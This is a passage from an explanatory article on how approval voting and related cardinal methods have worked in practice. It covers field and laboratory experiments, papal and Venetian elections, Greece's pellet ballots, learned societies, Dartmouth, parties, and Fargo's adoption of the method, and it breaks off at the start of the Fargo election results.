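| Le Pen | 16.9 | 25.1 |
| Jospin | 16.2 | 32.9 |
| Bayrou | 6.8 | 27.1 |
| **2007** | | |
| Sarkozy | 31.2 | 35.9 |
| Ségolène Royal (Socialist) | 25.9 | 41.6 |
| Bayrou | 18.8 | 42.8 |
| Le Pen | 10.4 | 13.9 |

Under approval voting in 2002, Le Pen drops from second place to fourth, behind Jospin and Bayrou. A runoff between the two most approved candidates would have been between Chirac and Jospin. In 2007, Bayrou beats both candidates who reached the actual runoff, which Sarkozy won.

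The finding about Le Pen is fairly safe, since he gained much less from the extra marks than Jospin or Bayrou did. Bayrou's lead of 1.2 points in 2007 is much less certain. The model gave Sarkozy a weight of 1 and Bayrou a weight of 0.00465. This amounts to assuming that, among the 588 people who approved both men, practically all those who approved nobody else had voted for Sarkozy, which is hard to believe. Before any correction, Bayrou had 1,340 approvals, Sarkozy 1,216 and Royal 1,176. Bayrou therefore led with or without the correction, but the order of the other two depends on it.

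Bayrou appealed to both sides. Among those who approved Bayrou, 44 percent also approved Sarkozy and 43 percent also approved Royal. Only 231 people approved both Sarkozy and Royal.

Also in 2007, Balinski and Laraki tried Majority Judgment at three polling stations in Orsay, and it too elected someone other than Sarkozy. *Balinski & Laraki's Orsay Range Voting experiment*, a page by campaigners for score voting, presents this as a success for score voting, although the experiment didn't test that method.

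### Polarising candidates and broadly acceptable ones

The 2012 experiment used a more direct correction. The ballot asked participants how they had voted officially, and 1,294 of them, or 55 percent, gave a usable answer. About 41 percent of these said they had voted for the Socialist François Hollande, against 28.6 percent of voters nationally, so each Hollande voter's ballot counted for about 0.7 in the adjusted results. The researchers weighted the ballots of the other nine candidates' voters in the same way. *Who's Favored by Evaluative Voting?* (Baujard, Igersheim and colleagues, 2014) compares the official result with approval voting and with score voting on three different scales. The figures below cover the six leading candidates, and the last three columns give their ranks under score voting.

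| Candidate | Official (%) | Approval (%) | Approval rank | Scale −1 to 1 | Scale 0 to 2 | Scale 0 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hollande | 28.6 | 49.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sarkozy | 27.2 | 40.5 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Marine Le Pen | 17.9 | 27.4 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Jean-Luc Mélenchon | 11.1 | 39.1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Bayrou | 9.1 | 39.2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Eva Joly (Greens) | 2.3 | 26.7 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

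Hollande, who won the real election, also won under all four alternatives. The order below him changed a good deal, which Baujard and colleagues explain by dividing the candidates into two types. "Exclusive" candidates arouse strong feelings for or against and draw their support from one part of the electorate. "Inclusive" candidates are acceptable to many people who would not make them a first choice.

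The ballots fit this division well. Among people who had voted for another candidate, 12 percent approved Le Pen and 19 percent approved Sarkozy, compared with 30 percent for Hollande, 31 for Mélenchon and 33 for Bayrou. Sarkozy's own voters approved 2.07 candidates on average, fewer than any other group, while Mélenchon's voters approved 3.30. On the score ballots, Sarkozy and Le Pen received many low grades, a fair number of high ones and few in between.

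This is good evidence that approval and score voting help candidates with broad second-choice support, but weaker evidence that they help centrists. Mélenchon, a left-wing candidate, gained about as much as the centrist Bayrou. *What approval voting reveals about the preferences of French voters*, another analysis of the 2012 ballots, found that many voters approved candidates on both the left and the right but skipped those in between, so a centrist can't count on approval from everyone on either side.

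The choice of scale also affected the rankings. Le Pen placed fifth on the scale from 0 to 2 but eighth on the scale from −1 to 1, behind two candidates with less than 2 percent of the official vote. A voter who knows nothing about a minor candidate can leave the line blank, which counts as 0. Zero is the lowest grade on most scales but the middle grade when −1 is available, so being unknown hurts a candidate less. Baujard and Igersheim had rejected the negative scale in 2007 because they feared it might elect an unknown candidate.

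Each scale was tried in only one city, though: −1 to 1 in Louvigny, 0 to 2 in Saint-Étienne and 0 to 20 in Strasbourg. There were about 430 usable ballots per scale on average, and the weighting can't remove every difference between the cities. Still, Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues (2017), in *How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting*, also conclude that the scales are not equivalent and that negative grades have a symbolic power that affects some candidates more than others. Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon find in a further study that longer scales give voters unequal weight, depending on how willing they are to vote strategically, as the theory of exaggerated scores predicts. Laslier (2019), in *Voter autrement*, reviews the whole series and thinks a scale as fine as 0 to 20 is probably unnecessary.

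In 2017 the experimenters also tested more unusual ballots, including one in Allevard-les-Bains on which 850 people marked each candidate "in favour", "neutral" or "against" (Laruelle 2018, *Voting and expressing dissatisfaction*). In *Retelling the Story of the 2017 French Presidential Election*, Baujard and Lebon interpret the approval ballots as showing that voters wanted change, but that many approved candidates from several camps, including both traditional and populist parties. The official result had suggested that voters rejected the established parties, since neither finalist came from the two that had long taken turns in power.

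### Germany and Benin

Germany offers a different test because voters there cast two votes, one for a local candidate and one for a party list. Alós-Ferrer and Granić, in *Approval Voting in Germany*, ran the French procedure in the small town of Messel during the Hesse state election of January 2008. Of the 1,909 people who voted in person, 967 took part. The Social Democrat won the local seat under both methods, with 45.9 percent officially and a 58 percent approval rate. The party vote changed more:

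| Party | Official (%) | Approval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 38.9 | 53.8 |
| Christian Democrats | 36.0 | 44.6 |
| Greens | 7.0 | 36.1 |
| Free Democrats (liberal) | 9.0 | 32.6 |
| The Left | 4.9 | 12.3 |
| Family Party | 0.2 | 9.6 |
| NPD (extreme right) | 0.8 | 2.8 |

There were two large parties on the official ballots and four on the approval ballots. Small parties with moderate programmes made very large proportional gains, while the extreme right gained much less.

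Unusually, the Messel results could also be checked against a later election, because the 2008 vote produced no government and Hesse voted again a year later. In between, the Social Democratic leader had tried to form a government with the support of the Left, after promising not to. The trial ballots showed how risky that was. Of the people who approved the Left, 77 percent also approved the Social Democrats, but only 18 percent of those who approved the Social Democrats also approved the Left. In January 2009 the Social Democrats lost 15 points in Messel, while the Greens gained 8 and the Free Democrats 7, the two parties that Social Democratic sympathisers had most often approved as well. One election in one town is weak evidence, but the approvals do seem to have indicated where voters might go.

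At six polling stations in Konstanz, 1,431 of 2,879 voters took part during the federal election of September 2009. The Greens officially came third, with 20.1 percent of the party vote. On the trial ballots, 58.1 percent approved them, more than any other party, so they would have won. This is the most dramatic reversal in any of the field experiments, but also one of the least reliable. Konstanz is a university town, half the voters declined to take part, and Alós-Ferrer and Granić compare the trial ballots with the official result without the kind of reweighting that the French teams used. People who volunteer for a university's experiment may well be friendlier to the Greens than other local voters are.

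Researchers tested whether the pattern holds in Benin, where political divisions are partly ethnic and regional, by offering voters approval ballots during the 2011 presidential election, which used a two-round system. *Three Essays in African Political Economy*, whose first chapter has Laslier and Van der Straeten among its co-authors, reports that approval voting raised overall support for more consensual candidates but did not eliminate ethnic voting, and may even have increased it. The two findings are compatible, because an approval ballot lets people support both a candidate from their own group and a consensual one. Approval voting may therefore help a unifying candidate win without weakening voters' attachment to their group.

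### What a trial ballot leaves out

Laslier distinguishes three ways a voting method can change a result. The mechanical effect comes from counting the same opinions differently. The psychological effect comes from voters adapting their ballots to the rule. The third is electoral competition, since a different rule may attract different candidates and campaigns. The field experiments capture the first effect well, the second only in part, and the third not at all.

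Voters had no stake in the trial results, as the 1985 contest shows, so they may have approved close rivals too readily. They also had no polls of approval ratings. The campaigns were fought under the official rule, which rewards a candidate who can hold on to 20 percent of the electorate and ignore the rest. In a 2022 preface to the study of the 2012 election, the economist Samuel Ferey notes that this encourages divisive campaigning in France and that nobody knows how candidates would adapt to another rule. Sarkozy might have campaigned for Bayrou's voters if he had needed their approvals in the first round. If so, the experiments overstate how much a polarising candidate would lose.

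The ballot was also new to everyone who used it. In Messel, many people admitted that they never read far down the official list of 17 parties, but they did read it when they could mark more than one. Some then refused to believe that the Violets and the Hessian Pirates were real parties, though both were on the official ballot they had cast minutes earlier. Small parties may have gained partly because people noticed them for the first time, and it's hard to say whether that effect would fade or grow with practice.

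Reweighting can't fully correct for the use of volunteers. It gives each candidate's supporters their proper share of the total, but it assumes that the supporters who declined to take part would have approved the same candidates as those who did. This is doubtful for Le Pen's voters in 2002, who were unusually reluctant to take part.

### Paid elections with a divided majority

Laboratory elections add the missing stakes by paying subjects according to who wins. The standard design, from Robert Forsythe, Roger Myerson, Thomas Rietz and Robert Weber, uses these payments to recreate Myerson and Weber's divided majority. Subjects in the majority earn the most if one of its two similar candidates wins, and those in the minority earn the most if the third wins. All subjects know the payment rules, and the group votes repeatedly.

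In *An Experiment on Coordination in Multi-Candidate Elections* (1993), Forsythe and colleagues tested only plurality voting. The minority's candidate won significantly less often when polls were held before the vote. The majority usually coordinated on whichever of its two candidates was listed first on the ballot, an arbitrary but useful signal. Groups that had voted together before also learned to coordinate, and with polls the majority's two candidates often alternated as winners.

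*An Experimental Study of Voting Rules and Polls in Three-Candidate Elections* (1996) also tested approval voting and Borda's method. The minority's candidate won occasionally under every rule, with or without polls. Races tended to narrow to two candidates under plurality, but approval voting and Borda's method often produced close three-way races, similar to the three-way tie that is one of Myerson and Weber's equilibria for approval voting. By the end of a series of elections, most ballots were consistent with one equilibrium, though different groups settled on different ones. So the majority still had to coordinate under approval voting. Plurality could work tolerably well with good polls, though it meant abandoning one of the majority's candidates.

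Bouton, Castanheira and Llorente-Saguer, in *Divided Majority and Information Aggregation*, study a majority whose members want the same thing but have different information. In an invented example, 60 voters want whichever of A and B is better, but 40 of them have a correct hint that it is A and the other 20 have a misleading hint that it is B. Another 40 voters support C.

| How the 60 vote | A | B | C |
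|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, each follows the hint | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Plurality, all agree beforehand on B | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Approval, a quarter of each group marks both | 45 | 30 | 40 |

Under plurality, voters who follow their hints risk electing C, and voters who agree on a candidate in advance can't use what they know. Under approval voting, if some of them mark both A and B, A can beat both B and C. In the laboratory, as in theory, the majority did better under approval voting than under plurality, and subjects voted strategically. This result favors approval voting more clearly than the 1996 experiment did, probably because the majority's members had no conflict of interest, which the Burr dilemma requires.

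People follow the theory less closely when it is harder to apply. For *Strategic, Sincere, and Heuristic Voting under Four Election Rules* (2010), Van der Straeten, Laslier, Nicolas Sauger and André Blais placed subjects and candidates along a line and paid each subject more the closer the winner was to them. The assumption that subjects maximise their expected payment predicted individual ballots very well under plurality and approval voting, but poorly under a two-round system, where subjects seemed to use simple rules of thumb. Under ranked-choice voting, they mostly ranked the candidates sincerely. Most people can therefore work out whom to approve when they know everybody's position, but voters in a real election never do.

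*Voting for Compromises* reports three laboratory experiments on compromise, with 5,820 participants in electorates of various sizes. Plurality and rank-order systems often selected selfish options, while approval voting and Borda's method tended to select more equal or more efficient options and avoid extreme ones. The two methods differed when the efficient option benefited a majority. A German research project that also produced Granić's study of the divided majority reached a similar conclusion. *Approval Voting*, the German Research Foundation's summary of the project, adds that approval voting's results held up under psychological pressure and when the experimenters described the choice differently, for instance as "us vs. them", while the results of other methods did not.

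These are the best-controlled results supporting the claim that approval voting elects compromises, because the researchers know from the payments which option is the compromise. In real politics, people also disagree about which candidate that is. The 2012 ballots suggest that many French voters see a centrist as one more candidate to accept or reject, rather than as a halfway point between left and right.

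## Approval voting in states, learned societies, universities and parties

Voters who tried approval ballots in French and German polling stations knew that these ballots wouldn't count. Cardinals, Venetian nobles, Greek voters and engineers have used approval ballots to fill real offices, in Venice for five centuries. The effect of approval voting is hard to isolate in these elections, because they can't be rerun under another rule and the institutions often changed several rules at once. Many institutions also added a condition, such as a two-thirds requirement or a veto, that isn't part of the approval voting reformers propose.

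### Popes and doges

From 1179 a pope needed the votes of two-thirds of the cardinals. McLean, Lorrey and Colomer explain in *Social Choice in Medieval Europe* that this threshold was meant to make the result stable, since a losing third that wanted to elect somebody else would have to persuade half of the winner's supporters to switch. The rule produced stable results but long vacancies. During the longest, which lasted 34 months, the public besieged the cardinals in a bishop's palace, took off the roof and let in only bread and water. In 1274 Pope Gregory X made a milder version of this treatment law, requiring cardinals to live together in one locked room, without income, on a diet reduced to bread, water and wine after the ninth day.

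According to FairVote's *Voting method debates go way back*, cardinals used approval ballots in 41 papal conclaves between 1294 and 1621. An average of about forty cardinals took part, and each could vote for several candidates. They voted repeatedly until one name appeared on at least two-thirds of the ballots.

The Center for Election Science credits the new ballot with ending the deadlocks, because the conclave of December 1294 chose a pope within a day. But Celestine V, who became pope earlier that year, had also restored Gregory's lock-up, which other popes had suspended. The first election under the lock-up, in 1276, had taken one day without approval ballots. After the suspension, cardinals took more than seven months in 1277, six in 1281, almost eleven in 1288 and 27 in 1292–94. McLean and colleagues credit the lock-up for the short conclaves after its return, and the 1276 election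 is good evidence for that. Approval ballots may have helped too, but the two reforms came together, so their effects can't be separated.

Because the two-thirds rule meant that a ballot could elect nobody, a cardinal could also approve a second candidate to see whether others would, then drop him in the next round. This was less risky than under ordinary approval voting, where a careless mark can decide the election.

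The practice risked electing someone through token votes. In 1559 an ally of one cardinal privately asked many of the others for a token vote, to spare his friend the embarrassment of getting none. The cardinals who agreed had no way of knowing how many others had been asked, and the friend appeared on 17 of 32 ballots. FairVote calls this close to victory, though he was five short of the 22 needed for a two-thirds majority.

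The Church abolished approval ballots after the conclave of 1621. FairVote, which promotes a rival method, mentions this kind of manoeuvre but thinks the Church made the change mainly because a single vote was simpler and treated all the cardinals equally. Repeated rounds were enough to find a candidate with broad support. In *Electing Popes*, Colomer and McLean (1998) similarly interpret the medieval rule changes as rational answers to the political problems of the time.

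Venice came closer to the modern method. Between 1268 and 1797, a long chain of lotteries and votes selected 41 electors, who then chose the doge, the head of the republic. They voted for or against each of ten candidates separately and could support as many as they liked. The candidate with the most favourable votes won if he had more than 25. This was approval voting with a minimum of about 60 percent. McLean and colleagues cite a 1986 study by Marji Lines showing that the long selection process made the final 41 impossible to predict, and so hard to bribe in advance.

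### Greece, 1864 to 1923

Greece used approval voting in national elections for longer than any other country is known to have done. Its constitution of 1864 required secret voting with pellets, a method that the Ionian Islands, newly united with Greece, had already used. Handwritten ballots had worked badly under the previous king because most voters were illiterate and local bosses could fill in their ballots for them. About 71 percent of Greek men could not read in 1870, according to Warren Smith's *Approval voting elected the Greek parliament 1864-1926* (2015). Smith campaigns for score voting and calls his history very preliminary.

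Every polling station had one tin box for each candidate. Half of each box was white, for "yes", and the other half black, for "no". The voter took a lead pellet from a bowl, held it up to show that he had only one, put his hand into a tube on the box and dropped the pellet to one side or the other. Woollen cloth inside muffled the sound. He then did the same at the next candidate's box. According to Greek Reporter, a voter who skipped a box faced a fine and imprisonment. The first general election of this kind took place in May 1865.

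This was essentially approval voting. Every voter had to vote at every candidate's box, so the number of "yes" votes determined the number of "no" votes, and counting the noes added nothing. An old note in the New York Evening Sun observed that nothing prevented a Greek from voting for more than one party. The one real difference is that a modern approval voter can overlook an unfamiliar name, while a Greek voter had to vote "no" at that candidate's box to withhold approval. In Greek, "they blackened him" still means that voters rejected somebody.

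The Hellenic Parliament's *Elections* dates the use of the divided boxes from 1844, but the more detailed histories agree that paper ballots lasted until the constitution of 1864. National elections stopped using the pellets after 1923.

Greek parties went through three phases under the same ballot. From 1864 to 1874 the country had 21 governments, none lasting more than 18 months, and the king picked prime ministers without regard to their support in parliament. In 1875 the politician Charilaos Trikoupis persuaded him to appoint only those with the declared confidence of the deputies. That gave small parties a strong reason to merge, and by the mid-1880s two blocs, led by Trikoupis and Theodoros Diligiannis, dominated. In 1910 Eleftherios Venizelos's Liberals, a new party, won by a landslide.

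Smith sees the Liberals' rise as a sign that two-party politics is easier to escape under approval voting than under plurality. The Greek record supports this only weakly, because the two-party system arose from a change in how kings chose governments, and the Liberals came to power after an army revolt in 1909 had discredited the old parties. It is safer to conclude that approval voting is compatible with both a fragmented parliament and a two-party one. It does seem to have suited politics centred on individual candidates. Greek Ancestry's *Milestones in Greek Electoral History, pt. 1* (2023), following the historian Ilias Nikolakopoulos, says that voters began to judge parties rather than individuals only after paper ballots had replaced the pellets.

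Greece gave up the pellets for several reasons, few of which concern how approval voting picks winners. By the early twentieth century about half the population could read, so the original argument for the pellets had weakened. Fraud was also a problem. Each candidate had a separate box, so anyone could wipe out a candidate's votes by overturning the box, which mixed the yeses with the noes and made them impossible to count. In 1910 the politician Alexandros Papanastasiou told parliament that court officials could not watch so many boxes at once. The constitution of 1911 no longer required pellets, and paper ballots returned in the local elections of 1914 and the parliamentary election of 1926.

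Smith also suggests a political reason. In 1920 the Liberals lost heavily in seats despite winning a slight majority of the vote, which probably made proportional representation attractive. The explanation is plausible, although a party's share of the vote is hard to define when every voter has judged every candidate. Proportional representation didn't last either, and Greece switched between it and majority systems until 1956.

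### Crossed-out names and UN straw polls

When Poland and the Soviet Union began to allow competitive elections for some offices in the late 1980s, voters crossed out the candidates they opposed instead of marking those they supported. Brams and Fishburn (1992), in *Approval Voting in Scientific and Engineering Societies*, call this "disapproval voting" and note that it is logically equivalent to approval voting, because every name not crossed out counts as approved. This holds only if officials accept a ballot with several names left on it and count it for each of them.

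Even then, an untouched approval ballot supports nobody, while an untouched crossing-out ballot supports everybody. Neither changes the differences between candidates' vote totals, but a voter who crosses out only one hated name approves all the rest, including candidates they have never heard of. Brams and Fishburn expected the psychological difference between the two ballots to matter but knew of no study that had measured it.

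They also named the secretary-general of the United Nations as probably the best-known official elected by approval voting. That stretches the term, because a disapproval from one of the Security Council's five permanent members works much like a veto. The council's 15 members hold a series of straw polls, in which each can approve a candidate, disapprove or express no opinion. A candidate also needs at least nine approvals. One with twelve approvals and a permanent member's disapproval would therefore normally lose to one with nine approvals and no disapprovals. The polls only guide the council's formal vote, which settles the recommendation. As in approval voting, however, members judge each candidate separately, so the polls can reveal a compromise candidate who would be few members' first choice.

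A few other public votes have used elements of approval voting. In a 1990 statewide advisory referendum, Oregon voters could approve any number of five plans for financing schools. In Latvia's parliamentary elections, which use proportional representation, voters can mark individual candidates for or against. Sweden used a proportional version of approval voting in the early twentieth century, in which a ballot counts for less as the candidates it approves win seats.

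### How the societies came to adopt it

Professional societies were the first large electorates to use modern approval voting. The Econometric Society used a modified form to elect fellows from 1980, and the National Academy of Sciences used it in the last stage of choosing members from 1981. Four larger societies adopted approval voting in 1987 and 1988.

| Society | Members at adoption | Path to adoption |
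|---|---|---|
| Mathematical Association of America (MAA) | about 30,000 | Board vote in 1985, members' vote in 1986 |
| The Institute of Management Sciences (TIMS) | about 7,000 | Trial ballot in 1985, council vote in 1987 |
| American Statistical Association (ASA) | about 15,000 | Internal elections in 1986, then a change of bylaws |
| Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) | about 300,000 | Board vote in 1987 after a near upset |

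Insiders were decisive nearly everywhere. The MAA's president, Lynn Arthur Steen, had written about voting methods for *Scientific American*, and the president of TIMS, John Little, ran the trial ballot with Fishburn. At the ASA, the chairman of the elections committee had read about the method and proposed it. The American Mathematical Society had a more practical reason for adopting approval voting in 1992, as it had found its ranked ballots too laborious to count by hand. It kept plurality for offices where a change would have meant amending the bylaws.

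Brams and Fishburn note that three societies to which Brams belonged, including the American Political Science Association, resisted any electoral reform. These societies have many political scientists as members and rarely hold contested elections. The ASA did adopt approval voting, but by 2003 it had not held a society-wide election with more than two candidates since then, so the method could not have affected the results.

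The IEEE's adoption was the exception to these quiet ones. Its board had nominated two candidates for president-elect each year since 1982. In 1986 Irwin Feerst, a critic of the leadership who had reached the ballot by petition, ran against both and took 35 percent of the 52,405 votes. The board's nominees split the other 65 percent or so, and Feerst beat one of them and finished 242 votes behind the other.

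The board first responded by nominating only one candidate in 1987. Feerst helped force a vote on a constitutional amendment requiring at least two nominees, and 57 percent of members supported it, short of the two-thirds it needed. Because most members wanted contested elections, the board considered a runoff, but that would have been expensive and required a constitutional change. In November 1987 it adopted approval voting instead and agreed to nominate at least two candidates for each office. Feerst protested that the change was aimed at him and at the "working engineers" he claimed to represent. In the next year's election, he finished last of four candidates.

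### What the society ballots show

Most of what researchers know about these elections comes from Brams, Fishburn and Nagel, who studied the ballots. All three advocated approval voting and had helped bring it to the societies concerned. They published enough of the counts for others to test some of their conclusions.

The IEEE's 1988 election is the most revealing because the published data show how many voters chose each possible combination of the four candidates. A and D were the board's nominees, B was a petition candidate who had once served on the board, and C was Feerst.

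| Candidate | Approved alone | Approved with others | Total | Approval rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,738 | 17,335 | 28,073 | 51.3 |
| D | 8,521 | 15,471 | 23,992 | 43.8 |
| B | 6,561 | 13,192 | 19,753 | 36.1 |
| C (Feerst) | 7,626 | 3,595 | 11,221 | 20.5 |

The approval rates leave out 1,100 blank ballots. Many voters used their extra marks to oppose Feerst (C). A, B and D, everyone except Feerst, were marked together on 5,605 ballots, while no other set of three appeared on more than 148. Brams and Nagel found that the candidates could be placed on a line in the order D, A, B, C, with Feerst far from the others, and that 84 percent of the voters who marked two or three names chose adjacent candidates. In the other societies, members who marked several names combined them more or less at random, which suggests that their elections were not about factions or policies.

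The same counts make it doubtful that approval voting stopped Feerst. If the same people had voted under plurality, he could have received at most 11,221 votes, one from everyone who approved him. A would have had 10,738 votes from those who approved only A, and would have needed 484 more from the 15,862 people who approved A and others but not Feerst. Feerst would almost certainly have lost to A. His support seems to have fallen sharply since 1986, when 35 percent of voters gave him their only vote, because only a fifth approved him in 1988. B may account for some of that drop by offering discontented voters another choice, although they were free to approve both.

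The same method suggests that A was probably also the Condorcet winner. There were 15,123 voters who approved A but not D, and 11,042 who approved D but not A. Another 12,950 approved both and 15,612 approved neither, so their preferences between the two are unknown. If voters never approved a candidate while leaving out one they liked better, D could have beaten A one to one only by winning these other voters by more than 4,081 votes, or about 57 percent to 43 if all of them had a preference. The same comparison favors A more strongly against B and Feerst. The ballots cannot settle the matter, however, because they record no preferences among approved candidates or among unapproved ones.

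Brams and Fishburn maintained in 2003 that approval voting had almost always elected Condorcet winners in practice, with one known exception. But in most society elections, nobody collected the rankings that could have revealed an exception. In 1998, the political scientists Michel Regenwetter and Bernard Grofman tried to work around the missing rankings by using a statistical model to reconstruct voters' preferences in seven elections. They found that the approval, Condorcet and Borda winners generally coincided. This is encouraging, but the result depends on the model's account of how preferences turn into approvals.

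The one exception was the 1999 presidential election of the Social Choice and Welfare Society, whose members specialize in voting theory. The society used approval voting but also asked members for rankings, and 76 ballots were cast. The winner had two more approvals than the runner-up but would have lost to the runner-up by four votes head-to-head. Saari pointed out that most methods that award points by rank would have chosen the runner-up. Brams and Fishburn considered the election a toss-up, and the score under Borda's method would have been 60 to 59. One close election with so few voters is weak evidence of how often approval voting fails. The best evidence that it can change a winner is still the 1985 TIMS trial, where members filled in both ballots.

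Critics also feared that approval voting would elect the "lowest common denominator", a bland candidate whom many people tolerate and nobody much wants. To test this, Brams and Fishburn divided voters into narrow ones, who marked few candidates, and wide ones, who marked many. A bland winner should do well among wide voters and badly among narrow ones. The MAA's 1987 election, with five candidates, shows how the test works:

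| Candidate | From ballots with one mark | With two | With three | With four | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 848 | 276 | 122 | 21 | 1,267 |
| C | 652 | 264 | 134 | 34 | 1,084 |
| D | 660 | 273 | 118 | 31 | 1,082 |
| B | 618 | 275 | 127 | 32 | 1,052 |
| E | 303 | 132 | 87 | 30 | 552 |

A won because of the voters who marked a single name, and trailed B, C and D among those who marked three or four. A was therefore the opposite of a lowest common denominator, a candidate many voters accept but few prefer. In twelve of the 16 elections in the four societies, the winner led both among voters who approved few candidates and among those who approved many. In the other four, the winner was stronger among voters who approved few, as A was in the MAA election.

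Every winner in the 16 elections led among narrow voters, wide voters or both, but approval voting does not guarantee this. If narrow voters give A 50 approvals, C 45 and B 10, and wide voters give B 50, C 45 and A 10, C wins with 90 approvals to 60 each for A and B, without leading in either group.

The finding answers the critics' fear for these societies, with two reservations. Brams and Fishburn treat a single mark as a sign of strong support, but a member who knows only one of the candidates, or who is voting strategically, will also mark one name. The MAA result raises the opposite worry, that a winner may lack broad approval, since only 32 percent of voters approved the winner, A. Approval voting can identify a broadly acceptable candidate only if voters mark the candidates they accept. Society elections are also a poor guide to how a hard-fought public election would go, because their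 candidates rarely attack one another and turnout is sometimes near 10 percent.

### Why the IEEE and Dartmouth gave it up

Opponents of approval voting usually cite two organisations that adopted it and later abandoned it. The IEEE, by far the largest society to use it, dropped it in 2002. Its executive director, Daniel Senese, told Brams that few members were using the method "and it was felt that it was no longer needed". FairVote quotes a harsher account from a December 2004 letter in the IEEE's newspaper. According to the letter, 80 percent of members had not used approval voting, most of those who commented disapproved of it, and some had refused to vote because of it.

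Stephen Unger, an engineering professor at Columbia University, gives a different explanation in *The politically incorrect (but perhaps actually correct) theory*. He says the leadership adopted approval voting to reduce Feerst's chances and ended it because Feerst had died. Warren Smith, who published the piece, had heard the same from several other members. Brams, who had helped bring approval voting to the IEEE, said this seemed accurate, but added in a book that there might be other reasons he did not know of.

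The two accounts are more compatible than either writer suggests. Senese's phrase "no longer needed" implies an earlier need, which arose when two similar nominees faced an outsider. A second mark has no effect in a two-candidate race, and members who never see the benefit of extra marks will probably regard them as a nuisance. Unger's theory explains why the leadership lost interest, and the letter explains why few members objected. Neither shows that approval voting elected the wrong people. The IEEE's history does show that an organisation may drop a voting method once the problem it was adopted to solve has gone. Brams warned the IEEE that crowded races could return because it was now easier to get on the ballot.

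Alumni of Dartmouth College in New Hampshire elect some of its trustees. Between 2004 and 2007, under approval voting, candidates who had reached the ballot by petition and criticised the college's leadership won four seats in a row against official nominees. In 2009 more than 10,000 alumni voted, and 82 percent of them chose to replace approval voting with single votes and a runoff.

FairVote sees the result as evidence against approval voting. It argues that the method works for narrowing a list of job applicants but fails in competitive elections once some voters realise that a second mark counts against their first choice. The Dartmouth contests were competitive, but another explanation is factional interest. The petition candidates' supporters could unite behind one name, while several official nominees divided the support of the other alumni, so those who backed the leadership had reason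 to want a different rule.

Approval voting is supposed to prevent this kind of split, since supporters of the official nominees could have voted for all of them. Either too few did so, which would be the Burr dilemma in practice, or the petition candidates were more popular. The size of the majority for repeal also weakens the factional explanation. It would be hard to reach 82 percent without many alumni who had no quarrel with the petition candidates, and a system with one vote each and a majority winner is easy to support on its own merits. The repeal is therefore better evidence that approval voting was unpopular than that it had elected the wrong trustees.

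Dartmouth students elected their student body president by approval voting from 2011 to 2016. The winner was approved by 41 percent of voters in 2011, 32 percent in 2012 and under 40 percent in at least three of the later years. Most voters marked only one name, and the winners' totals were low, similar to those in plurality elections.

### Parties

Parties can change their internal rules without asking a legislature, so they have tried cardinal methods more freely than governments have. Pennsylvania's Democratic state committee used approval voting in a presidential straw poll in 1983. The German Pirate Party uses it for most elections at its conventions. The Greens in Munich use it to choose delegates, giving each member as many votes as there are candidates. The Libertarian National Committee and several state Libertarian and Green parties in the United States have also adopted it. These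 electorates are small and mostly agree on politics, which makes them similar to the learned societies.

The Independent Party of Oregon held its own approval votes in 2011, 2012, 2014 and 2016 to choose nominees for public office. Oregon allows several parties to nominate the same candidate, and this party has often nominated people who were also running for a larger one. In its 2016 presidential contest, no candidate had more than 32 percent support, and the party ended up without a nominee. It switched to STAR voting in 2020. Barring a tie, STAR's runoff gives one finalist a majority of the voters who have a preference between the two, which approval voting can't guarantee. But that majority excludes voters with no preference between the finalists, so STAR would not have given the 2016 candidates broader support.

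The largest party-style vote under a cardinal method was France's Primaire populaire, a citizens' primary meant to unite the left behind one candidate for the 2022 presidential election. In January 2022 about 393,000 people graded seven candidates online under Majority Judgment, on a scale from "very good" to "inadequate". Christiane Taubira, a former justice minister, won with a median of "good". Yannick Jadot of the Greens and Mélenchon both had a median of "fairly good", and the tie-breaking rule put Jadot second and Mélenchon third.

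The ballot produced a clear winner from a field that would have split the vote on a single-choice ballot. The primary failed anyway, because Mélenchon, Jadot and the Socialist Anne Hidalgo had refused to take part and ignored the result. Taubira became one more left-wing candidate, failed to collect the 500 endorsements from elected officials that French law requires, and withdrew in March. A voting method can prevent vote splitting only among candidates who accept the outcome. The voters were also volunteers attracted by the idea of unity, so their grades don't show what the left as a whole thought of Mélenchon, who later finished far ahead of the other left-wing candidates.

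## Fargo, North Dakota, 2018 to 2026

Fargo, North Dakota's largest city, filled offices by approval voting in three elections, unlike the French left's primary, whose result the candidates could ignore. The state banned the method in 2025, and Fargo returned to plurality in June 2026, so the approval elections can now be compared with plurality elections before and after them.

### How Fargo came to approval voting

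Fargo's voters elect a mayor and four commissioners citywide, on a non-partisan ballot, for four-year terms. Two commission seats usually come up at once. In those elections, the old plurality rules let voters mark up to two names, and the top two candidates won without a runoff.

Fargo's trouble with plurality voting began in April 2015, when Tony Gehrig won a single seat against five other candidates with 3,181 of 14,591 ballots, or 22 percent, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* page of Reform Fargo, which later campaigned for approval voting. In June 2016 eleven people ran for two seats, and Tony Grindberg and John Strand won with votes on 30 and 28 percent of the ballots. Institute H21's *Approval voting in Fargo* (2024) reports that both winners said they were uncomfortable with having so few votes. H21 is a Czech organisation that promotes its own multiple-vote method.

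That August the commission created a task force on elections, at the urging of Grindberg and Gehrig. The City of Fargo's *Election and City Governance Task Force Recommendations* lists seven voting members, including Jed Limke, an engineer who contacted the Center for Election Science while researching the options, and Arlette Preston, who later won a commission seat under approval voting. In February 2017, after ten public meetings, the task force proposed approval voting and two extra commissioners. Reform Fargo argues that a runoff would lengthen campaigns and favour people with money or free time, because the law requires at least 95 days between the two rounds.

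The commission took comments, postponed the matter several times and in December 2017 refused to put the proposals on the ballot. Limke's group then needed 1,411 signatures to force a vote and handed in 2,000. While it was collecting them, nine candidates ran for two commission seats in June 2018, and Gehrig and Dave Piepkorn each won with marks on about a third of the ballots.

Measure 1 passed on November 6, 2018, by 30,092 votes to 17,282, or 63.5 percent, and carried every precinct by at least 15 points. It introduced approval voting for mayor, commissioners and municipal judge, while the school and park boards kept the old rules. It also required officials to report each candidate's votes as a percentage of all ballots cast. The state's results site continued to divide each candidate's votes by the total number of marks, which has confused discussion of Fargo ever since.

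### The approval elections of 2020, 2022 and 2024
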